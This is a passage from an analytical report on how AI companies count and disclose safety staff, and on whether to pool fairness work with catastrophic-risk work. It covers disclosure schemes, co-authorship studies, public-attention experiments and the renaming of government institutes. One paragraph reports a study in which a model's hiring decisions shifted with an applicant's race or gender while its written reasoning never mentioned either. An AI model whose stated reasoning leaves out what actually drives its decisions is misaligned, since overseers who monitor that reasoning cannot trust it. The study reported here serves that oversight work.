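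Classifying work by the risk it addresses avoids that problem. The company publishes a list of the risks it regards as catastrophic, perhaps the four in the EU's code, and sorts projects rather than people. The discrimination study goes under responsible AI. The persuasion study counts as catastrophic-risk work if its purpose was to learn whether a model could sway large populations. Honest people at the company might disagree about that, but outsiders could at least see the list and challenge it. The rule works badly for general tools. Clio, which Anthropic described in 2024, groups users' conversations by topic without showing analysts the individual chats. Analysts can use it both to learn what people use a chatbot for and to find networks of accounts that are abusing the model, so it doesn't fit under any single risk.

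Counting by hours would suit the Google DeepMind employee best, because the morning could go in one column and the afternoon in the other. An Anthropic researcher who spent four months of the year on discrimination and eight on persuasion would add a third of an FTE to one line and two-thirds to the other. The hypothetical developer already counts its champions this way. But people are bad at remembering how they spent their time, and worse when they know which figure their managers want to increase. Hours spent on something like Clio still need a separate rule.

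Outsiders can count output without the company's help, as Delaney and colleagues did with papers. Under this method, each of Anthropic's two studies counts as one, even if one took three times as long as the other. Governance officers would add little to the count because they rarely publish anything. The council produces decisions that the public mostly doesn't see, and one decision about a model might cover both bias and hacking.

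Hours seem the fairest basis for dividing staff where they keep good records. For researchers who work on one long project at a time, the risk their work addresses is a reasonable substitute. If the invented developer moved all 20 of its societal-impact researchers into the catastrophic-risk line, the share would rise from 5% to 6%. The 40 governance officers matter more because the release rules they write probably cover both bias and biological weapons. Moving them as well would raise the share to 8%.

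The company could avoid much of the argument by reporting shared staff on a third line. It would then list 100 FTEs on catastrophic risk, 90 on fairness, ethics review and champions' work, and 60 in governance and societal impact who do both kinds of work. Readers would know that the catastrophic-risk share is between 5% and 8%, which is a wide range but still well below the pooled 12.5%.

### What existing disclosure schemes cover

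The EU's code comes closest to a duty to report on resources. Its text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists four responsibilities that a company must assign and describe in its safety framework: overseeing systemic risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that management, and checking that the whole arrangement is adequate. To be presumed compliant, a large company must also ensure that the executive who monitors the risk doesn't run research or product development. The people in these roles must have appropriate resources, but the code doesn't require the company to publish how many staff that means. The company can also publish only a summary of the framework, with commercially sensitive parts removed.

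Official guidance has concentrated on the division of responsibilities. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) has a detailed checklist for assigning responsibilities but only a set of priorities for resourcing them, on the grounds that responsibilities most need clarification. A company that wants to know how many evaluators would be "appropriate" may find little more than the code's own definition, "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose".

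Any staff count under the code would probably be closer to the catastrophic-risk figure than to the pooled total. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension during drafting over whether "systemic risk" should mean mainly extreme risks or give equal weight to matters such as fundamental rights. The code's descriptions of the four risks that every signatory must assess barely mention rights, but companies must consider risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination, when they look for other systemic risks. A fairness researcher would therefore be counted mainly at companies that had identified biased output as a systemic risk of their models.

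The EU's AI Office could ask companies to break down their safety staff totals and then compare the answers. It gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler 2026, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But the Act's confidentiality rules cover what companies send to the Office, so this would do little for journalists, job applicants or investors.

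The Future of Life Institute's index already grades companies separately on current harms and existential safety, then averages these grades with those for four other domains to produce an overall grade. These are some of its grades for July 2026.

| Company | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
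| Meta | D+ | D− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | C− | F |

Meta gets a higher overall grade than Z.ai but does worse on current harms. Someone who cared mainly about harms AI is already doing and saw only the overall grade would rank the two companies in the wrong order. The example of the invented developer showed the same problem.

The two grades measure different things, though. For current harms, the institute looks mostly at results, such as how models score on safety benchmarks and how the company responded to serious incidents. For existential safety, it looks at plans, internal monitoring and research, since nobody can score a company on preventing something that hasn't happened yet. Anthropic's B− for current harms and D+ for existential safety therefore don't show that it puts more effort into current harms. One of the institute's own reviewers also called the current-harms domain "not a fully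 representative assessment of current harm". Separate staff figures would at least measure both areas in the same unit.

The institute's staffing question left out fairness and ethics teams, so even complete answers would have provided only one of the two figures. Four of the nine companies didn't return the survey, and Google DeepMind returned it but seems to have left the question about teams blank.

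The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford, scores developers on what they disclose about their models. Its 2023 edition had 100 indicators, including whether a developer disclosed the wages of the people who label its data. Ethics researchers care about that figure, but a count of safety staff would not include it, however detailed the breakdown. Stanford HAI reports that transparency about foundation models improved in 2024 and then declined in 2025. It also finds that nobody has the standardised data needed to track fairness over time. If a company reported that its fairness team had doubled, outsiders would have trouble telling whether its products had become fairer.

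The G7 countries set up the Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD runs, so that developers could publish accounts of how they manage risk. At least 20 had done so by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which lists risk identification, evaluation metrics, mitigation and data security among the contents, but not staff numbers. The framework is based on the G7's 2023 code of conduct, which has a principle on research and investment that covers societal, safety and security risks together. A company could respond to it at length about bias and briefly about loss of control, or the reverse. The OECD has begun to analyse submissions under a second version of the framework, starting with *Inside AI risk management*, and a future version could include questions about the two staff figures and the rule for dividing mixed staff.

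### Burden, gaming and a harder division

Companies can object that all this takes time. If each of the invented developer's 340 people spent a quarter of an hour a week recording hours, the total would be 85 hours, or about two full-time jobs, which is less than 1% of the 250 FTEs. It would be more annoying for the champions, who spend only about four hours a week on the work. Sampling two weeks a year would take much less time and probably be accurate enough. Even that would be unreasonable for a start-up with five people on all of this, and the EU's code already allows simpler compliance for small companies.

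The effort of reporting is also a poor explanation for why companies don't give these numbers now. The Future of Life Institute asked for only an approximate number for each team, which a manager with a staff list could produce in an afternoon, but only Z.ai supplied one. A company may have other reasons, such as not wanting rivals to know where it is hiring, or expecting the number to look small.

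A more serious objection is that companies can still game separate reporting. It stops them from counting ethics reviewers as catastrophic-risk staff, but they can inflate that total in other ways. Suppose the invented developer also has 150 engineers who build chatbot filters, and it counts them all as catastrophic-risk staff because some of what they block is dangerous enough. Its catastrophic-risk total would rise from 100 to 250 and its share from 5% to 12.5%, the same as the pooled figure that separate reporting was supposed to improve on. To prevent this, companies need to report product-safety staff separately too, or say how many of them are included in other totals.

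Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that companies still partly define safety by their own criteria, and that the AI Office can't easily compare the results. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make their choices visible without dictating them. She is writing about how companies test models and decide that they are safe, but the idea also applies to counting staff. One company could divide people by team and another by hours, as long as each disclosed its method.

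Readers should still be careful when comparing those two companies. Following one company over time is easier if it keeps the same rule or, when it changes the rule, recalculates the previous year's figures. If the invented developer switched from counting staff by team name to counting them by hours, and its catastrophic-risk line rose from 100 to 115, recalculating the old figure by hours would show whether it had hired anyone. An outside auditor could check this from staff lists and a sample of time records. Without some check, readers mostly have to take the company's word that it followed its published rule.

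The last objection comes from people who want the two communities to work together. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think AI labs shouldn't have separate ethics and safety teams, and a form with two boxes gives a company a reason to keep them apart. Managers would see the two lines side by side every year and might start competing over them. A researcher whose method could reduce both bias and deception would have to pick a box or have someone else pick one. The dispute over the EU's code suggests that this worry is reasonable, since people fought over the meaning of "systemic risk" and rights ended up with a much smaller place in the list that every company has to follow. That dispute was about legal duties, though, and a staffing table has less at stake. Most large developers also already have separate teams, so a table would record an existing division.

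A separate line for shared staff would help somewhat, because a manager could add to it without taking people from either of the other two. It would also be the easiest of the three lines to inflate, so the company would have to name the teams it includes.

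## How far the two kinds of work overlap

A separate line for staff who do both kinds of work would be a small addition to a company's figures if it covered 20 people, but the main part of them if it covered 200. The number also affects whether the two groups should be pooled. If the same researchers use the same methods to make models fair and to keep them under control, readers learn little from separate counts, and one total may be more accurate. If few people do both, a pooled total mostly combines people whose work is largely unrelated.

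No developer has published the number of staff who do both kinds of work. The closest evidence comes from research papers, which outsiders can count and sort without a company's help.

### Who writes papers with whom

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from the 2020–2025 proceedings of twelve conferences. Nine cover machine learning or language processing in general. The other three are AIES, FAccT and SaTML, which is about secure and trustworthy machine learning. They searched the papers for 114 terms associated with safety, such as "reward hacking" and "loss of control", and 102 associated with ethics, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". In a trial, the terms alone produced many false matches, so they then used a language model to screen each title and abstract and discard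 papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442.

Papers with only safety terms counted as pure safety (2,874 papers, or 44.6%), those with only ethics terms as pure ethics (2,959, or 45.9%), and those with both as mixed (609, or 9.5%).

These labels depend heavily on vocabulary. "Jailbreaking" is a safety term and "hate speech" is an ethics term, so a paper on jailbreaking a chatbot into producing hate speech would be labeled mixed even if all its authors were safety researchers. "Explainability" is on the safety list, although many ethics researchers work on explaining automated decisions to the people they affect.

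Authors look far more mixed than papers. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51% had a mixed record. This is partly because a single mixed paper is enough to make an author mixed. If a researcher works only on safety but each paper has a 9.5% chance of including an ethics term, the chance that at least one of five papers is mixed is 1 − 0.905⁵, or 39%.

Roytburg and Miller's main result points the other way: 83.1% of collaborations were between two people in the same community. To see how unusual that is, suppose that safety researchers fill a fraction *p* of the places in all collaborations, and that everyone chooses partners without regard to field. The expected share of same-field pairs is then

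*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Roytburg and Miller also give separate figures for safety researchers (73.5%) and ethics researchers (68.2%). The three percentages imply that of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were between two safety researchers, 36 were between two ethics researchers and 17 were between the fields. That makes *p* about 0.55, so random mixing would put about 51% of collaborations within one field. Collaborations between the fields were about a third as common as they would be under random mixing.

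Roytburg and Miller describe the 83% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on one side, which is hard to reconcile with their own labels. Someone who has written only pure safety papers can't have co-written a paper with someone who has written only pure ethics papers, because that paper would have to be both. The 17 cross-field collaborations must therefore involve mixed authors whom Roytburg and Miller assigned to one side.

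Co-authors also tend to be placed in the same field because any paper they share counts towards both their records. Suppose every author writes three papers, a coin toss decides the field of each paper, and two authors share one of them. If each author is assigned to the field of most of their papers, the two will match 62.5% of the time, even though nobody prefers partners from their own field. The fair comparison for the 83% is therefore probably well above 51%, so the separation looks real but smaller than the gap between those two figures.

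Roytburg and Miller then traced the shortest chain of co-authors from each safety researcher to each ethics researcher. About 230 people, or 5% of the authors, accounted for 88.1% of these links. (The paper's abstract refers to 5% of papers, but the calculation is about authors.) Any field with a few very prolific authors would show a similar concentration, so the figure doesn't show that contact between the fields depends on a few individuals. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5% still accounted for 86.4%. When they rewired the network at random, keeping each person's number of co-authors the same, the figure was 77.0%.

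The two communities aren't far apart either. A chain of five steps or fewer linked 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with an expected 21.5% if the labels were random. It linked only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure, two ethics researchers are slightly further apart than an ethics researcher and a safety researcher.

### Shared risks and remedies

Roytburg and Miller suspect that the barriers between the fields are more social than intellectual. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared what the two communities write about, which provides a way to check this. They took their ethics papers from AIES and FAccT, and their safety papers from labs, individual researchers and their earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone*.

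One of the two researchers read all 3,550 titles and abstracts and labelled each paper with up to three risks and three remedies from lists they had drawn up together. This researcher labelled every paper twice, first using the list for the paper's own field and then using both fields' lists, to catch overlaps such as an ethics paper about a safety risk.

| | Mainly in ethics papers | In both | Mainly in safety papers |
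|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Lack of recourse against automated decisions, surveillance of workers, unequal effects of climate change | Opaque models, poor benchmarks, weak governance, changing data, malicious use | Tampering with reward signals, self-improving systems, collusion between AI agents |
| Remedies | Involving affected people in design, measuring and reducing bias, studying labour conditions | Learning human values, explaining models, resisting attacks, removing private data | Reading a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, tracing circuits inside it, containing its capabilities |

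The ethics papers concentrate on bias in automated decisions, which appears in 843 of them, or 48%. Jailbreaking and cyberattacks appear in seven.

The middle column is substantial, but researchers who share a subject don't always have the same aim. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, ethics researchers usually want explanations so that people can hold someone accountable after a system fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. Their aims can also differ when data changes. If a bank takes a lending model into a new country, an ethics researcher might check whether the gap between men's and women's approval rates has widened, while a safety researcher might check whether the model still works at all. One engineer could run both tests in an afternoon, but a model that passed one could still fail the other.

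Some of the separation also comes from how they chose the papers. AIES and FAccT are conferences for work on ethics and society, and the safety collection excludes papers that aren't mainly about safety, so it was unlikely to contain many methods for reducing bias. Fairness papers presented at general machine-learning conferences are in neither collection, though they are common. AIES and FAccT supplied only 1,349 of Roytburg and Miller's papers, so even if all of those were pure ethics, at least 54% of the 2,959 pure ethics papers came from other conferences. Those papers may be closer to safety research in method, since their authors were writing for other engineers.

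Roytburg and Miller's collection has less of this problem because 77% of it comes from general conferences, though their lists of terms also sort the papers to some extent. Both studies support the fairly cautious conclusion that the fields share many subjects but most papers belong recognisably to one field.

The fields may also be converging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the wording of the two sets of abstracts year by year and found that it has become more similar, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics papers. They caution that AI writing tools, which make everyone's prose more uniform, may be part of the reason.

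### Papers with more than one topic

Stanford HAI's AI Index allows a rougher check. It counted 1,521 responsible-AI papers for 2025 and gave them 1,756 topic labels: 641 for security and safety, 462 for fairness and bias, 405 for transparency and explainability, and 248 for privacy and data governance. That is 235 more labels than papers. If every paper has at least one label, between 79 and 235 papers (5% to 15%) have more than one, depending on how many labels each of those papers has.

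The assumption seems safe because Stanford HAI found the papers by searching for keywords for the four topics. The 15% covers every combination of topics, such as privacy with security or fairness with transparency, so the share of papers about both fairness and safety must be lower unless every paper with two labels combined those two.

However, the labels do not closely match the division between responsible AI and catastrophic risk. Stanford HAI's keywords for security, listed in the appendix, include "fraud detection" and "cybersecurity", so the 641 papers include work that few alignment researchers would recognise as their own. Safety researchers also use "interpretability", which comes under transparency, and "machine unlearning" (making a model forget part of what it has learned), which comes under privacy. An alignment researcher looking for signs of deception inside a model and a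 fairness researcher looking for signs of bias could therefore each write a paper labelled only "transparency". The two papers would not be counted as overlap, even if they used the same method.

### A safety technique applied to hiring

One experiment shows how far such a method can carry over. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models to decide which job applicants to interview. They kept the CVs the same and changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant. They also told the models not to discriminate, using four versions of the instruction.

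In a simple version of the test, the instructions worked and the models treated the groups almost equally. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, text about its culture from its careers page, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, and any bias that appeared favoured Black and female applicants. For Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap grew from 2% to 11%.

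To remove the bias, they edited the models' internal workings. As a language model reads, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about white people and for texts about Black people, and took the difference between the averages. After some rescaling, this gave them a direction, *u*, that stands for race inside the model. For any applicant, the activation *v* has a reading along that direction, written *v·u*. They replaced every reading with the midpoint, *b*, between the two groups' average readings:

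*v*′ = *v* − (*v·u* − *b*)*u*

If texts about white people had an average reading of 4 and texts about Black people an average of 2, every applicant's reading would be set to 3, and the model would have much less to discriminate on. The same was done for gender, at every layer.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5% in all cases and below 1% in most. It also worked when the clue to an applicant's race was membership of a college alumni group instead of a name, although Karvonen and Marks had found the directions to edit using a separate set of invented scenarios. Two of the four edited models lost less than half a point on a standard test of general knowledge, while the other two, both versions of Google's Gemma 3, lost 1.1 and 3.7 points. Editing requires access to a model's internals, so Karvonen and Marks tried it only on models that anyone can download. Their bias tests also left out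 detailed job descriptions and covered only two racial groups and two genders.

The technique had already moved between the fields. Karvonen and Marks connect it to earlier attempts to erase protected attributes, such as race, from a model's internal representations. Researchers later used similar edits to study why chatbots refuse dangerous requests, and Karvonen and Marks borrowed their version from that work. Their project also drew partly on people and money from the catastrophic-risk side, since Marks works at Anthropic and Karvonen had a grant from Open Philanthropy.

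Part of the experiment is useful to both fields. Some safety researchers hope to catch a misbehaving model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and the written reasoning never mentioned either. If a model's reasoning can leave out a bias that its developer has tried to remove, it might also leave out something more dangerous. The edit itself is purely fairness work, since taking race out of a hiring decision does nothing to keep a model under human control.

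This is the best evidence here that the two aims share methods, but it comes from one experiment on models that developers have since replaced. It also suggests that a company could move an interpretability researcher between work on hiring bias and work on deception with little retraining, and a headcount by skill would not show the change.

### When one improvement damages another

Work on one aim can set back another even when the two share methods, as when fairness training made Kemmerzell and Schreiner's image classifiers less robust. Stanford HAI reports that they also tested differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that nobody can pick out an individual's data. It improved privacy on all four sets of face images but made the classifiers less fair, and in some set-ups accuracy fell by up to 33 percentage points. Training on more varied images to improve robustness did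 the least damage, with only small losses in privacy and fairness, and it also raised accuracy and made the classifiers easier to explain.

In a 2025 study that Stanford HAI describes, Wasif and colleagues simulated hospitals training a shared model to detect Alzheimer's disease without exchanging patients' scans. Stronger privacy protection lowered the model's accuracy by 14.8 percentage points. The effect was worst for hospitals with less data, where missed diagnoses rose by 21.4%. Two methods that used encryption instead of noise kept the results fairer, but needed two to three times as much computing power. A company that can pay for the extra computing power could therefore avoid some of the conflict between privacy and fairness.

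A third study is weaker evidence. Cecchini and colleagues scored 11 language models and found that the ranking changed with the quality they measured. Llama 2 7B scored 0.98 out of 1 for avoiding toxic output, while Mistral 7B scored only 0.39 but did well on robustness. Mistral's developer may have put little effort into teaching it to refuse, so the scores don't show that making it robust made it toxic.

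None of the three studies measured loss of control or help with weapons, so they can't show whether fairness work helps or hinders catastrophic-risk work. The clearest conflicts they found are between privacy and fairness, and staff in those two areas are already counted in the same responsible-AI total. If conflicting aims were a reason to split a headcount, the imaginary company would have to split its 240 responsible-AI staff before separating them from the 60. Conflicts are a better reason for teams to work together, because someone has to decide how much accuracy or fairness to give up for privacy.

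### From papers to company staff

Research projects seem easier to sort than researchers. Only 9.5% of the papers Roytburg and Miller studied were mixed, compared with 51% of the authors who had written two or more. A company that divided its figures by project would therefore have fewer doubtful cases than one that put each person in a single category.

At the invented developer with 250 FTEs, the teams most likely to publish are alignment, evaluation, fairness and societal impact, which have 170 FTEs in total. If 10% to 15% of their work was too mixed to classify, 17 to 26 FTEs would be open to dispute. By comparison, pooling adds 150 FTEs to the developer's catastrophic-risk total.

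A company's share of mixed work could be quite different from the share in the two large studies, neither of which separates company researchers from academics. Ahmed and colleagues found that companies' responsible-AI papers are more technical than academic ones, so corporate fairness researchers may share more methods with their alignment colleagues than the conference papers suggest.

Co-authorship is also a poor record of who works together day to day. Engineers who maintain testing tools that both teams depend on may never appear on a paper, while two people can be co-authors because one spent a day helping with the other's experiment.

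The other 80 of the hypothetical developer's 250 FTEs are ethics reviewers, governance officers and champions, few of whom write papers for their jobs. The governance officers probably do more mixed work than anyone else in the company, because their release rules can cover both kinds of risk. Almost none of them appear in studies of papers, so there is the least evidence about the staff who are hardest to divide between the two kinds of work.

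## Whether pooling costs either side money, attention or political support

If few people do both kinds of work, a gain for one group could be a loss for the other. Many AI ethics researchers think talk of extinction draws attention and money away from people AI already harms. Some people who work on catastrophic risk fear that disputes over bias will turn politicians against anything called "AI safety".

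The effects of pooling on attention, money and political support need separate evidence. A voter can worry about both biased hiring software and engineered pandemics, but a company with one vacancy has to choose which team gets it.

### Public attention

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, each of whom took part in only one. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

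One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* to make them sound alike. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely those harms are within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating.

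| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
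| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low *P* means that chance alone would rarely produce a change this large. The adjustment corrects for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three of 69 tests would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 even if the headlines had no effect.

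Only one of the seven results on immediate harms points towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The third experiment had more participants, and each rated every statement instead of one from each category. It found a small rise, so the earlier drop may well have been chance. The paper's title makes a slightly stronger claim than these results support. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says more carefully that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

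Participants also started out more worried about immediate harms than existential ones. In the third experiment, they rated immediate harms as more likely and AI as more capable of causing them, but expected both kinds of harm to have about the same impact.

The experiments have two main limits. People answered soon after reading five headlines, but the ethics researchers' complaint is about years of coverage. Rating scales also let people call everything serious, whereas a newspaper editor with one free slot or a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that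 influential plans for governing AI make well-documented social and environmental harms harder to see.

A much smaller survey, of 82 students, agrees with the experiments. Students who first answered questions about AI safety were no less concerned about AI bias afterwards, and were somewhat more supportive of policies against it (a standardised effect of 0.23). Concern about the two subjects was also correlated (0.28), with either one accounting for about 8% of the variation in the other. This evidence is weak because the survey was a project for a course on AI safety, the sample was small, and the effect on policy support was the only significant one among several comparisons.

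Concern about present harms might even lead people to pay more attention to catastrophic ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for campaigning or policy organisations, argue that messages about extinction haven't produced lasting public pressure. In their message tests, concern about AI rose more when people heard about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. A campaigner worried about extinction might therefore do better to start with those subjects. But they don't include discrimination, and someone alarmed about jobs won't necessarily support spending to prevent loss of control.

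*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes each step of the distraction argument. In one version of that argument, talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which then draw effort away from present harms. The paper replies that ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear, and that more investment in AI needn't mean less work on the harm it does. It also observes that companies have recently expressed strong concern about immediate harms that affect their brands. Their spending may not reflect that concern, though.

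### Company budgets

No AI developer has published figures showing whether its spending on responsible-AI and fairness work rises or falls with its spending on other safety work. The closest cases are all inconclusive.

In April 2024 Google moved the responsible-AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind. Google's *End-to-end responsibility* (2024) presents the move as a way to make accountability clearer. The move probably also brought fairness researchers closer to the managers who fund work on severe risks. If fairness and severe-risk work compete for money, those managers would know. An outsider who saw the research division spend less on fairness that year couldn't tell whether Google had cut the work or moved it.

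OpenAI's Superalignment team did go short of processors, but fairness work uses so few that it can hardly have been the reason.

Companies also pool some of their money. Google and its partners in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, set up an AI Safety Fund that gives grants to researchers. According to Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), the fund's priorities were biosecurity, cybersecurity, and a third area that combined the evaluation of AI agents with synthetic content, but not fairness. Fairness work lost funding only if the companies would otherwise have spent this money on it, though an ethics researcher could reasonably resent the omission.

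Outside the companies, some grants to ethics organisations grew after talk of extinction from AI surged in spring 2023. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 ($114,000 a year) and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023 (about $443,000 a year). Its support for Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. But Ford is a major funder of AI ethics, so these grants don't show what happens when a funder has to choose between the two fields. Money from one field can also fund work in the other, as Open Philanthropy's grant to Karvonen did.

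Even good accounts from one company wouldn't show whether pooling took resources from either group. Suppose the imaginary company increases its catastrophic-risk staff from 60 to 120 and its responsible-AI and ethics staff from 240 to 300. Both groups have grown, but if the whole company grew by half, the second group would have needed 360 people to keep its share of the staff. The missing 60 positions might have gone to catastrophic risk, or the company might never have planned to add them.

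To find out, a researcher would need several years of spending figures from many companies, and could then estimate

*E* = *a* + *bS* + *cR*

where *E* is a company's spending on responsible AI and ethics, *S* is its spending on catastrophic risk and *R* is its total research budget. If *b* is −1, every extra dollar for catastrophic risk takes a dollar from ethics. If it is zero, there is no such link, and if it is positive, the two rise together.

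Even then, *b* could mislead, because a public scandal might make a company spend more on both, which would hide any competition between them. A change imposed from outside would give a better test. If a law made developers above a certain size hire more people to test for dangerous capabilities, researchers could compare companies just above the limit with companies just below it to see whether hiring the testers led companies to cut fairness jobs.

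Testing the effect of pooling itself is harder still, because it requires comparing companies that publish one combined total with similar companies that publish two separate totals. Microsoft's two combined headcounts don't help, because there is no obvious company to compare it with.

### Bias and safety in Washington

The worry that pooling could reduce political support predates the events that seem to confirm it. In March 2024, Albergotti reported that one person at a meeting of a committee that advises the White House on AI had noticed a concern that a broad definition would make "AI safety" mean what conservatives call "woke AI". Mike Solana, a venture capitalist and critic of content moderation, was already saying that the confusion of terms helped people "obsessed with the DEI stuff" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

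In March 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that housed the US AI Safety Institute, sent the institute's outside partners a new agreement. *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) reports that NIST removed both "AI safety" and the fairness terms "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partners. It also told them to give priority to reducing "ideological bias", a phrase that had appeared in an executive order President Trump issued that January. Biometric Update, a trade publication, gives a similar account.

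NIST deleted both "AI fairness" and "AI safety" when it could have deleted only "AI fairness", which fits the prediction well. The institute also had the kind of broad remit that critics had warned about. Albergotti describes it as running from nuclear weapons to privacy and workers' skills.

Another explanation, unrelated to bias, is that the new administration wanted less regulation of AI and disliked what its predecessor had built. In February 2025 Vice President Vance argued for lighter rules at an international summit in Paris, and the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration. Fortune (2025) connected the threat of deep cuts at the safety institute to this approach and to Trump's hostility to Biden's policies. The expected cuts at NIST went well beyond AI. A former Commerce Department official told Axios (2025) that it would be a mistake to cut staff working on AI safety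 or on CHIPS, the government's semiconductor programme. Nobody had accused the semiconductor staff of promoting "woke AI", so at least part of the threat had another cause. The administration might have treated the institute much the same even if the institute had never worked on fairness.

The order that Trump signed in July 2025 targeted the fairness side of the dispute. It bars federal agencies from buying AI from companies whose chatbots show partisan bias, and it counts diversity programmes and critical race theory as examples. According to Michigan Public (2025), the order calls such ideas "an existential threat to reliable AI". The White House also planned to remove diversity language from federal guidelines on AI risk.

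Trump kept the word "fairness", however, saying the government would deal only with AI that pursued "truth, fairness and strict impartiality". A company that sells to federal agencies may therefore need staff to test its models for political slant, and a responsible-AI headcount would probably count them with the people who check hiring tools for discrimination. Some work could satisfy both definitions of fairness. The bias that Karvonen and Marks removed from hiring decisions had favoured Black and female applicants, and an official who disliked diversity programmes would presumably also want it removed.

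### Britain's narrower institute

Britain is a useful comparison because its AI Safety Institute was narrow from the start, which Nelson disliked. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute in a UK government press release of 14 February 2025, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

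Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the beginning. If they were right, the institute lost very little by giving up work on bias. It still lost the word "safety" from its name, but it gained a team on criminal misuse and closer links with the security services. A narrow remit may have helped it keep political support, but Britain and the United States had very different governments, so we can't tell from this one comparison how much the remit mattered.

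The announcement worried people who study AI's effects on society. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute as saying he was "deeply concerned". The AI Now Institute objected to the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory because it thinks advanced models introduce their own security weaknesses when used by the military.

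Ten days after the press release, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through its Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. This resembles the division of labour that Albergotti had recommended. Whether fairness work benefited depends on how much money the other programmes had, and Kyle gave no figures for either side. He also said that the government couldn't ignore risks from "the models themselves", so loss of control stayed on the agenda.

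The British government's institute gave up the subjects that political parties fight over, but it took on more work on fraud and child abuse images, which are already hurting people. The government therefore didn't draw its line between present and future harms. The two-line report that supporters of separate reporting want would do little to shield responsible-AI staff from politics, because people who protect children would still be counted on the same line as people who measure racial bias.

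By late 2026 neither country had restored the old names. The AI Security Institute had moved to the Cabinet Office, with a mission to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Its work still reached beyond weapons and crime. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) lists joint research with the institute on whether misaligned models harm people's well-being and on how AI might affect the labour market.

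By June 2026 NIST had dropped "Safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a group of outside organisations that helps it develop standards. The US institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation about a year earlier, according to FedScoop. The National (2026) reports that the consortium will now focus on "AI innovation and adoption", with six task groups on measurement and evaluation. Some of the old technical work continues. Microsoft has begun research with the renamed centre on detecting attacks that compromise AI agents while they work.

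The label "AI safety" became a political liability in Washington, but work on severe risks continued in both countries without it. Nothing public shows that officials turned against the label because they associated it with work on bias. Internal drafts or testimony might show this, for example if they recorded someone at NIST proposing to keep "AI safety" and a superior replying that it sounded like "AI fairness".

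### The wording of company reports

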